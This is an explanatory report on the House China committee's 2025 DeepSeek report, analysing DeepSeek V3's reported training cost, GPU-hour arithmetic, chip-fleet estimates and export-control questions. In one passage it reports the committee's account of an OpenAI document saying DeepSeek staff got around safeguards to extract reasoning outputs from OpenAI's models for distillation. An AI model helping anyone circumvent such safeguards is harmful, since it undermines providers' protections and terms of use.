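# "DeepSeek Unmasked": the House China committee's 2025 report and the dispute over DeepSeek's training cost

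## The report and what it alleges

The US House Select Committee on China (2025) published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an investigative report about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, on 16 April 2025. The committee accuses DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its chatbot's answers, copying American AI models and running on Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. DeepSeek claims to have trained a leading model for less than $6 million. The committee never mentioned that figure, but journalists soon discussed the report alongside the claim, and many readers now take the report for a rebuttal of it.

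### DeepSeek, its models and its chips

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, in 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang had also founded and that uses machine learning to trade, provided the money. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House science subcommittee, Greg Allen attributed some of the company's engineering skill to its origins in High-Flyer. Trading firms often run their own data centres and work hard to find unorthodox ways of making them faster.

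DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company built R1 by further training the V3 base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of V3's final training run, the one that produced the released model, at $5.576 million, excluding all earlier research and experiments.

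The Soufan Center, in *The Geopolitics of DeepSeek* (2025), named that cost claim as one of the main reasons for the stock market panic a week after R1 appeared. If a small Chinese company could build such a model so cheaply, American companies might not need the huge numbers of chips they planned to buy. Nvidia, the American designer of those chips, lost about $589 billion of market value on 27 January, nearly 17 percent. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, reported it as the largest one-day loss in any company's history.

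Engineers count training compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours. The dispute over DeepSeek involves four Nvidia chips, which differ largely because of US export controls, the rules that forbid selling certain chips to China or require a licence for it. Allen told the subcommittee that the controls of October 2022 limited a chip's processing power and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Those limits kept two powerful chips, the A100 and the newer H100, out of China. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with a slower interconnect, which it could sell there for about a year, until the government tightened the limits in October 2023. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Nvidia could sell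 it in China without a licence until April 2025, when the Trump administration began to require one (Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). The committee published its report that same week.

### What kind of document it is

The House created the Select Committee on China, as it is usually called, in January 2023 and renewed it in 2025. Its official name refers to the "strategic competition" between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), its "sole authority" is to investigate China's economic, technological and security progress and to recommend policy, and it cannot act on any bill. The committee's *Rules of the Select Committee* let the chair issue subpoenas. The chair, John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan, and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois,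 released the DeepSeek report together in April 2025.

When the committee writes that it "found" something, it means that legislators and their staff concluded it. No judge weighed the evidence, and nobody had to prove a charge to a legal standard. The committee printed no reply from DeepSeek. Claims Journal reported that neither the company nor the Chinese embassy immediately answered reporters' questions on the day of publication.

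### Four findings, stated with unequal confidence

In its summary, the House Select Committee on China states without qualification that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data" to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. The report is more cautious later on. It acknowledges that the extent of the data transmission "remains unconfirmed" and concludes that the app "can function" as an intelligence asset, which is a claim about its potential use.

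On censorship, the committee asserts in the report's summary that DeepSeek covertly manipulates its results to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. In support, it later writes that "it has been reported" that DeepSeek alters or suppresses its answers in 85 percent of cases on topics the party considers politically sensitive.

The committee considers it "highly likely" that DeepSeek copied other models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The summary calls this distillation "unlawful", though the rules the committee cites in the body are OpenAI's terms of use, which bar customers from using OpenAI's outputs to build competing models. The heading of the section on this allegation refers to "potential" unauthorized distillation, but two paragraphs later the committee states as fact that DeepSeek personnel worked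 under aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels.

The committee qualified its finding on chips, writing that DeepSeek's model "appears" to run on advanced Nvidia chips and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands that are "currently restricted" from export to China. It cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, that DeepSeek has at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the H800, the H100 and the A100.

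Only copying and chips bear on what DeepSeek's models cost, and these are the two findings that the committee hedged in its own summary.

### Ownership, and what the committee wants done

Before its findings, the report briefly covers who controls DeepSeek. A partnership in Ningbo formally owns 99 percent of the company, and Liang holds the majority of that partnership. The House Select Committee on China describes DeepSeek and High-Flyer as legally distinct firms that work as "an integrated ecosystem" under Liang's control. It cites High-Flyer's $420 million in initial funding and the supercomputer the two companies share, Firefly, which has 10,000 A100s. This sharing complicates any count of DeepSeek's chips, because High-Flyer, a hedge fund with its own uses for computing, has access to some of the same hardware.

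The rest of the section describes looser ties to the Chinese state. DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou. Liang studied under a professor whose research includes military applications such as drone swarms. The committee also mentions links to state-connected hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that China's science ministry regards as strategic. None of this shows that the government directs DeepSeek's work, and the committee gives no example of this.

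The recommendations come in two groups. Ten proposals fall under the heading of export controls and the risks of Chinese AI models. Among other things, the committee wants:

- more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls;
- controls on further chips, with the H20 as the example;
- rewards and protection for whistleblowers who report violations;
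- a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models and on their use on government devices.

It also suggests that some exported chips should be able to verify their own location. The other group of recommendations is about avoiding "strategic surprise". The committee asks national security agencies to track China's progress toward highly advanced AI, include AI in their planning exercises and prepare contingency plans. It called DeepSeek's product "an imitation AI model" in its findings, but here it treats the company's emergence as a warning that China "remains capable of rapidly innovating" despite American efforts.

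The committee's recommendations are not binding, but part of its procurement proposal has since become policy. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their computer systems. The order was issued in late July and became public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. It covers only DeepSeek, whereas the committee had asked for a ban on Chinese models in general. In the committee's press release *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the order and promoted a bill, not yet passed, that would keep the AI models of all foreign adversaries off federal systems.

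### Where the evidence comes from

The report has eleven pages of text and 43 numbered notes. Three of the notes cite material that the House Select Committee on China holds itself. Two of these cite Chinese corporate filings, which the committee used to reconstruct DeepSeek's ownership structure. The third cites a document in which OpenAI told the committee it had found that DeepSeek employees got around safeguards to extract reasoning outputs from OpenAI's models, and used those models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee quotes the document at length but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check it or the filings from the report alone.

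The meetings with American companies are even harder to assess. The committee reports that "U.S. industry leaders" had "high confidence" that the copying took place, but it does not name them, say how many there were or describe what they showed. Some presumably compete with DeepSeek, as OpenAI does, which is a reason to treat their claim with caution. It is not a reason to dismiss the claim, because they may also be the only people with the account records that could settle the matter.

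Nearly everything else was already public. The section on data draws on DeepSeek's privacy policy, news reports and work by security firms such as NowSecure and Feroot. The 85 percent figure comes from a test published in January 2025 by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models. For its chip estimate, the committee relied on SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's financial filings and press reports about smuggling. It did not count the chips itself, and SemiAnalysis had cited anonymous industry sources, as Allen noted. On the day it published the report, the committee also wrote to Nvidia to ask whether and how the company's chips had reached DeepSeek, and it was still seeking the sales records that might have confirmed or corrected the estimate.

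The DeepSeek report is closer to a compilation of public reporting, plus one important private letter. The committee gathered more of its own material for a later joint report on Chinese AI models, in November 2026. For that report, it and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) requested documents from three American companies that had adopted such models or might have adopted them, reviewed internal evaluation records and received classified briefings.

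### The missing cost figure

The report does not mention the $5.576 million figure or the name V3, and it gives no estimate of what DeepSeek spent to train a model. Its notes cite a SemiAnalysis article with "True Training Cost" in the title, but only for chip numbers. The words "Training Cost" appear nowhere else in the report.

The report does mention cost in general terms. The committee describes distillation as a way to develop models "at reduced costs", and OpenAI's letter has similar wording. In one recommendation, the committee warns of a Chinese strategy to win market share with "low-cost, open-source models". The only sum the committee links to DeepSeek is the $420 million from High-Flyer. That is about 75 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, but it is funding for the company, whereas the V3 figure covers one training run.

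Reporters made the link to the $5.6 million figure, most directly at CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. In *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*, Derek Johnson wrote that the committee had given more detail about the resources behind R1. He recalled the "shocking" contention that R1 had cost just $6 million, then used the High-Flyer money and the 60,000 chips to argue that DeepSeek was "far from a scrappy startup". Johnson correctly noted that the $6 million covered only a final training run, but he attributed that run to R1 when the figure is for V3.

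Claims Journal ran a more neutral version, which mentioned DeepSeek's $5.6 million claim as background a few paragraphs after the committee's chip numbers. Windows Central also mentioned the $6 million alongside the House report, but said the challenge to that figure came from "a separate report", which estimated $1.6 billion in hardware. A reader of any of these stories could easily conclude that Congress had investigated the training cost and found it false.

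Nine months later, in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, committee chair Moolenaar quoted internal Nvidia records, according to which V3's full training took only 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s (House Select Committee on China, 2026). DeepSeek had calculated its $5.576 million cost figure from that count. Moolenaar did not dispute the low count and presented it as a sign of how much Nvidia's engineers had helped. The records only weakly confirm the count, however, because the quoted sentence matches one in the abstract of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* word for word. Nvidia's staff had probably copied the claim without measuring anything themselves.

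### How the press releases changed the claims

On 16 April, the committee's Republicans issued the press release *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), and its Democrats issued *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). Neither contains the cost figure, but both reword the report in ways that affect how people read it.

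| Subject | Report | Republican release | Democratic release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | DeepSeek "has" at least 60,000, by SemiAnalysis's estimate | "reportedly developed using over 60,000" | Same wording as the Republicans |
| Copying | "Highly likely" | "Was trained" on unlawfully obtained material | "Was likely trained" on it |
| Censorship | 85% of cases on politically sensitive topics | More than 85% of all responses | No percentage |
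| Nvidia's redesign of a chip for China | Followed the 2022 controls | Followed the October 2023 restrictions | Left out |

The change on chips matters most for the cost dispute. SemiAnalysis had estimated the total number of chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use for any purpose. Both releases described those chips as the equipment with which DeepSeek "was developed", and dropped SemiAnalysis's name. A company can own 60,000 chips and train a particular model on a small share of them, and DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048. Someone who knew only the releases would have good reason to think that the committee had contradicted DeepSeek's account.

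Both releases also call the company that owns DeepSeek "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought", but the report uses those words to describe the Hangzhou technology corridor, a government project. Both misspell the founder's name as "Lian Wenfang", which suggests that the two staffs edited a common draft.

The Democrats' version of the press release was more cautious than the Republican one. It kept "likely" in the sentence on copying and left out the 85 percent figure, the item on Nvidia's "corporate complicity", and a quotation in which Moolenaar, the committee's chair, calls DeepSeek a weapon of the Chinese Communist Party. The Republican release applied the 85 percent figure to everything DeepSeek's chatbot writes, although it was a rate for sensitive topics only. In a January 2026 letter, Moolenaar dropped the qualifications altogether. He wrote that DeepSeek "steals intellectual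 property" from American firms and "runs on" restricted chips, and the footnote cites only the April 2025 report.

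## Does a fleet of 60,000 chips contradict a $5.6 million training run?

It does not. The 60,000 chips are the estimated combined fleet of DeepSeek and High-Flyer, while $5.576 million is the price DeepSeek put on using 2,048 chips for about eight weeks. That price leaves out most of what DeepSeek must have spent before it could train V3, as the company acknowledged when it published the figure.

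### How DeepSeek calculated the cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* multiplies the GPU-hours used by $2, an assumed price for renting an H800 for an hour, and divides the hours among three stages. Nearly all went to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, for a total of 2.664 million. Extending the length of text the model can handle at once took another 119,000 hours, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000.

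| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | At $2 an hour | At $3 | At $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328m | $7.992m | $10.656m |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238m | $0.357m | $0.476m |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010m | $0.015m | $0.020m |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576m | $8.364m | $11.152m |

Only the $2 column is DeepSeek's. Spread over 2,048 chips, the total is 1,361 hours per chip, or about 57 days.

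The hourly price is an assumption, and DeepSeek may never have paid anyone $5.576 million, since it seems to run most of its own data centres. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour when they priced other AI companies' training runs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. At those rates V3 would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. Even doubling DeepSeek's price would bring the total to only about $11 million, so no plausible rental price would make this a hundred-million-dollar run.

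The research that DeepSeek left out of this total includes "ablation experiments", in which engineers train versions of a model with and without a feature to see whether the feature helps.

### The case against the figure

SemiAnalysis, the committee's source for the 60,000 chips, also published the best-known attack on the $6 million headline. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 31 January 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021. The analysts were confident that the two firms had spent more than $500 million on GPUs. They put the capital cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, roughly 290 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, and their operating cost at $944 million.

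They wrote of the $6 million headline, "This is wrong," and compared it to mistaking the cost of one item on a product's bill of materials for the cost of the whole product. DeepSeek had to invent the techniques that made V3 cheap, which took people and chips. One technique, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs to answer, and a team worked on it for several months.

This is a good argument against treating $6 million as the total cost of V3, but it isn't evidence that the final run cost more. Patel and colleagues described the $6 million much as DeepSeek had, as the GPU cost of a training run. They also wrote that the chips are in several places and that DeepSeek and High-Flyer use them for trading, research and answering users' queries as well as for training. They added that all AI labs have many more GPUs than they commit to any single run. They praised DeepSeek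 for being the first to reach this level of capability at this cost, and expected Western labs to copy its improvements almost immediately.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the research institute Ai2, had made a similar argument soon after V3 came out, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He called it "deceptive" to price a model by the market rent of the GPUs in its final run. At his market price of $30,000 per H100, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million to buy. DeepSeek also had staff to pay (the V3 paper lists 139 technical authors), and electricity for a large cluster can cost more than $10 million a year. Lambert guessed that a year of running DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million. He later added a note that his complaint was mostly about the public reaction, because DeepSeek had been explicit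 about what its figure left out.

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei accepted the $6 million figure. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for stricter chip controls, so he had little reason to favor DeepSeek. He rejected the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, because it compares one company's training run with other companies' entire budgets. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered better than V3, for a few tens of millions of dollars. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. Because V3 was also, in his view, somewhat weaker than year-old American models, he thought a training run costing an eighth as much as theirs would be "on trend".

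Amodei then compared the companies' total spending. If the reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips were right, the chips had cost around $1 billion, and DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI labs. He accepted both the $6 million training run and the $1 billion in chips as real.

### Checking the GPU-hours

Outsiders can partly check DeepSeek's count of GPU-hours, because the company released the V3 model for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, did this shortly after the release of R1. It worked out how much arithmetic the training required, then checked whether the chips could have done it in the time DeepSeek reported.

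V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that each token passes through only a small part of the model, in this case 37 billion parameters. For every token and every active parameter, training takes about six operations: two to compute the model's prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The total for pre-training is therefore

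6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI put the peak speed of an H800 at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision number format that DeepSeek used for most of the work. DeepSeek's 2.664 million GPU-hours are about 9.6 billion seconds of chip time, enough for 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations at peak speed. Dividing the number of operations used in training by this maximum gives a utilisation of about 23 percent.

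That number is unremarkable. Chips never run at full speed for a whole training run, because they spend some of it waiting for data from one another. A mixture of experts adds to the waiting, because the parts of the model that process a token are usually on different chips. DeepSeek's engineers found ways to shorten these transfers and run them during computation. Epoch AI calculated that otherwise one portion of the transfers could have taken 11 days, and all of them more than the 55 days that pre-training lasted.

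If DeepSeek had made up an hour count that was far too low, the calculated utilisation would have been implausibly high. If it had really used twice the hours it reported, utilisation would have been only 11 percent, which is hard to reconcile with its engineers' reputation for efficiency. Epoch AI concluded that the reported numbers were "if anything high" for a model of this design, and found no evidence of underreporting. Its calculation also assumed the slower of two versions of the H800, and the faster one would give an even lower utilisation.

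The weak point of this check is the figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens. As Amodei noted, outsiders can verify the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on, and more text would have raised the cost in proportion. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size. Only an enormous error would change the conclusion. For the run to cost $100 million at the same price and efficiency, DeepSeek would have needed about 265 trillion tokens, eight times the 33 trillion it reported for its much larger V4-Pro model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

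Other developers have reported similar amounts of computing. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, about 6 million hours on the newer H200 for Apertus-70B, and about 1.4 million H100 hours, or $2.75 million, for Olmo 3.1. The comparison is loose because these models differ from V3 in size, design and date, but it does show that a few million GPU-hours is an ordinary amount for a capable model. Meta's largest Llama 3 model was at the high end, with 30.8 million GPU-hours, eleven times V3's total.

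### The run as a share of the fleet

The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using are 3.4 percent of 60,000, and even that overstates the run's share because it lasted only two months. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s, the type DeepSeek says it used for V3. Those chips alone could provide 87.6 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3 took 3.2 percent of that. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on a fifth of its H800s without using any H100s, H20s or A100s. Whether it obtained all these chips lawfully does not affect how many hours the run took.

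If SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 chips was even roughly right, DeepSeek was among the better-equipped AI developers in the world, contrary to the belief that spread in January 2025 that it was a tiny start-up which had matched American companies with hardly any hardware. Lambert argued that V3 "would never have existed" without plenty of spare computing power for experiments. The cost of one training run doesn't show how many chips a developer has, so investors were wrong to conclude from the $5.6 million that AI companies could manage with a few thousand. For the same reason, the 60,000 chips don't prove that DeepSeek lied about its training cost.

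### What V3 cost to develop

DeepSeek left the cost of development out of its total, so outsiders have to estimate it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes eight smaller models that DeepSeek trained to test two features of V3. Four had about 16 billion parameters and four had about 229 billion, and DeepSeek trained each on between 540 billion and 1.33 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, the eight runs together required about a tenth as much arithmetic as V3's pre-training. That is a minimum for development, since the runs tested only two of many design choices and DeepSeek chose which experiments to report.

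Lambert's estimate is much higher. He thought the experiments behind V3's pre-training had probably used two to four times the computing power of the final run, which would add $11 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's own hourly price. AI labs usually test ideas on many small models before training a big one. Lambert's own team trained about 1,000 versions of a model called Tülu 3 before settling on a post-training recipe. His range leaves out other projects that contributed to V3, such as the early reasoning model that DeepSeek used to generate some of the training data.

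Newer evidence comes from two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs for the models each company had released made up 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6 percent.

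If V3's final run was a similar share of what DeepSeek spent on computing to develop it, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. This range is rough because it relies on only three percentages, which are estimates with wide margins and describe whole companies over about a year. MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent without its Hailuo models. DeepSeek may also have needed fewer experiments than a company at the frontier, because a follower can learn from what the leaders have already tried or train on their models' outputs. Denain and Wu looked for such an effect and found the evidence inconclusive.

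Both methods suggest that developing V3 took tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing, several times the published figure, not counting salaries and data. The fleet could easily supply that much. At the top of Lambert's range, the experiments and the final run total 13.9 million GPU-hours, about 16 percent of what 10,000 H800s provide in a year. The $1.6 billion that SemiAnalysis estimated for servers is far higher because it covers machines that last for years and that DeepSeek and High-Flyer also use for other work.

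### What DeepSeek and the committee have disclosed since

DeepSeek did not give a training cost for R1 when it released the model. Patel and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate, and suspected that the number would reveal more GPUs than the company wanted to admit having. DeepSeek gave the cost in September 2025, five months after the committee's report, when *Nature* published Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The details are in the paper's supplement and in an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1*.

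DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a preliminary model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. It then used the same number of chips for about 80 hours to train R1, and another 5,000 GPU-hours to create training examples. This adds up to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Since DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, the final training runs for both models together cost about $5.9 million.

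The disclosure renewed the old confusion. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says in its subtitle that DeepSeek made R1 "for $300,000", but explains in the text that this came on top of about $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek again counted only the final training. It mentions that it first tested its method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using A100s. The table of costs leaves out that work, which is a small, documented case of DeepSeek using other chips in its fleet for experiments.

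The R1 figure does not support SemiAnalysis's suspicion, but it is DeepSeek's own number, and peer review does not include an audit of a company's computers. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million, more than three times DeepSeek's figure. It came that close partly by luck, because it assumed that DeepSeek generated 65,536 sample answers at each training step, when the actual number was 512. Epoch's check of V3 is more reliable because it used numbers DeepSeek had already published.

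The Nvidia records in Moolenaar's letter of January 2026 add little independent support for the V3 figure. The House Select Committee on China quoted a sentence from the records that matches DeepSeek's abstract, and a phrase, "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", that also appears in the V3 paper. The letter is more useful as evidence of the committee's position, because Moolenaar's complaint that DeepSeek got "near-frontier performance" out of H800s with so little computing makes sense only if the reported amount of computing is roughly right.

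DeepSeek has given less prominence to the cost of its 2026 models. The abstract of the V3 paper included the model's GPU-hours, but the abstract and introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* include neither GPU-hours nor a dollar cost. They do contain enough information for a rough estimate. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training required about three times as much arithmetic as V3's. With the same chips, efficiency and hourly price, it would have cost about $16 million. DeepSeek may have used different hardware, which would change the estimate.

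### What would contradict the figure

No estimate of DeepSeek's fleet, however large, would contradict the $5.576 million figure. Cluster records could contradict it if they showed that the final run used more chips or lasted longer than DeepSeek reported. Proof that DeepSeek trained V3 on far more than 14.8 trillion tokens could also contradict it. Evidence that H800s rented for well over $2 an hour in late 2024 would raise the dollar amount but not the GPU-hours.

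An abandoned full-scale run would be a harder case, because DeepSeek could class it as research and leave it out of the total, while many readers would count it as part of V3's cost. DeepSeek wrote that it never had to go back to an earlier point during V3's training, but this covers only the run that succeeded. The committee has presented no evidence of any of these things, either in its report or in the letter about Nvidia.

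## Did DeepSeek obtain its chips illegally?

DeepSeek may have obtained some of its chips illegally, but nobody has proved it in public. Of the 60,000 chips the committee attributes to DeepSeek, 50,000 are of types that Nvidia could at some point sell to China without a licence. The other 10,000 are H100s, and the evidence about how DeepSeek got them comes mainly from anonymous sources.

The accusation combines three claims: the United States restricts a chip now, it already restricted the chip when DeepSeek acquired it, and DeepSeek took steps to evade the restriction. The committee makes only the first claim when it writes that DeepSeek reportedly uses "tens of thousands" of chips that are "currently restricted". That claim was correct for every chip type on the committee's list. But export controls apply to shipments, so a company that bought an H800 in early 2023 did not violate them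 by still using it in 2025.

### The dates of the controls

The United States barred exports of the A100 and the H100 to China in October 2022, according to a Reuters story carried by CTV News. It announced controls on the H800 on 17 October 2023 and at first gave companies 30 days to prepare, as Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported. Six days later the government told Nvidia that the rule was "effective immediately", according to a company securities filing quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The government extended the controls to the H20 in April 2025.

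| Chip | Estimated number | Restricted from | Lawful way for DeepSeek to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | October 2022 | Buy it before the controls |
| H800 | 10,000 | October 2023 | Buy it in the year or so before the controls |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 | Buy it at any time before the controls |
| H100 | 10,000 | October 2022 | No import without a licence, but possibly rental abroad |

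The A100s are the easiest to account for, since High-Flyer bought 10,000 of them in 2021. SemiAnalysis had already counted the 30,000 H20s in January 2025, so DeepSeek can't have bought them in violation of the April 2025 rule. The legality of the H800 purchases is less certain. DeepSeek had time to buy 10,000 before October 2023, but the committee gives no purchase dates, and some may have come through resellers afterwards. SemiAnalysis attributed DeepSeek's access to the chips to the lag in export controls.

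Half of the chips the committee listed under the heading "Export Controlled Nvidia Chips" were H20s, and in its recommendations the committee was still asking the government to control those.

Even an H100 could be legal for DeepSeek to use if the chip stayed outside China. According to *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, a June 2025 Reuters story carried by NDTV, Chinese companies could remotely rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. This was not allowed if the company was on a US trade blacklist, which DeepSeek was not, or if the exporter knew that the customer was helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The committee recommended controls on remote access, which suggests it knew about this gap. Its version of the SemiAnalysis list gives the chips to which DeepSeek probably has "current access", which could include rented ones.

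### Singapore

The committee sees "growing evidence" that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have coordinated to import banned chips. It quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese buyers were getting around US export controls to order Nvidia's newest chips, but the quoted sentence does not mention DeepSeek. Most of the other evidence concerns Singapore.

The committee's evidence includes a chart of Nvidia's revenue. In January 2022, China accounted for about a quarter of Nvidia's sales and Singapore for less than 5 percent. Singapore overtook China after the export controls began, but the committee calculates that chips shipped to Singapore brought in less than 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue. In February 2025, Singaporean minister Tan See Leng put that share at less than 1 percent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Tan said the rest of the revenue billed to companies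 in Singapore involved no shipments into the country.

The gap is what one would expect if Chinese buyers were ordering through Singaporean front companies, or if multinational companies were paying for chips through a regional office and having them delivered to data centres elsewhere. The committee wrote only that the revenue pattern "raises questions". On the day the committee published its report, Nvidia gave reporters the second explanation, saying that products sold through Singapore go to other places, such as the United States and Taiwan, and not to China. Only delivery records could settle this, and the committee asked Nvidia for some that day. According to Claims Journal, it requested information on customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and on who was actually using the chips.

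The committee was less careful about a criminal case. It writes that Singapore charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek", citing a Reuters story whose headline mentions only fraud that media link to Nvidia chips. The committee's next note cites a Tom's Hardware headline that names DeepSeek as the destination, but when Reuters returned to the case in June, it still attributed the DeepSeek connection to Singapore's domestic media.

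The charges are about lying to suppliers. Prosecutors accuse three executives of the Aperia Group of falsely telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025, that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). They accuse a fourth person, Li Ming, of similar lies to Super Micro on behalf of another firm. Nobody in the case is charged with violating US export controls, which Singapore does not enforce, as its Ministry of Home Affairs noted in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

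The case has grown since the committee wrote about it. Police have seized assets worth about 56 million Singapore dollars, nearly all of it in one bungalow. On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers that two other companies had acquired from Aperia. If each server held eight chips, a common number, the total would be about 7,300, not far below the 10,000 H100s on the committee's list. Singapore's authorities think the servers most likely contained items under US export controls. But prosecutors do not allege in any of the reported charges that any of the servers went to DeepSeek, and the first four defendants had not yet entered pleas in July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges* (2026).

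Police traced servers to Malaysia and have been investigating whether they were then sent to another country. In November 2026, the Ministry of Home Affairs complained that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with the company had produced little. The committee had recommended closer law enforcement partnerships with countries such as Singapore.

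The committee also cited a press report that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether DeepSeek had illegally imported chips from Singapore. The department has apparently published no finding. On 16 November 2026 the Department of Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud firm that Commerce had been investigating since 2024. They also said that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, but they did not mention DeepSeek. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist a week later, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

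### Nvidia's denial and the officials' allegations

In April 2025 Nvidia said that it followed the government's export rules "to the letter". Two months later, a spokesman told Reuters that the company's review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100".

Nvidia has an interest in this answer, and the spokesman did not describe the review. The statement also leaves out the A100s that DeepSeek has used. Nvidia may know what it sold to DeepSeek or its suppliers, but it could easily miss chips that were resold several times before reaching DeepSeek.

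The denial was a response to a question about American officials' statements. In the same Reuters story, a senior State Department official said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia" to evade export controls. The official spoke anonymously, gave no details about the shell companies and declined to say whether the attempt had succeeded. NDTV nevertheless said in its headline that DeepSeek "evaded" the controls.

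Three other unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s that it obtained after the ban. They thought the number was far smaller than 50,000, a figure that the head of another AI company had given on television in January. Reuters could not verify any number. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000 would fit both "large volumes" and "far smaller than 50,000".

These accounts make it more likely than not that DeepSeek had some H100s, though they may not be independent of one another. They are weaker evidence of how DeepSeek got them. If H100s reached China after October 2022 without a licence, somebody broke the rules, but it could have been a reseller, with or without DeepSeek's knowledge. An export licence application, a shipping record or a contract with one of the alleged shell companies would help settle this, but no official has produced one. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions.

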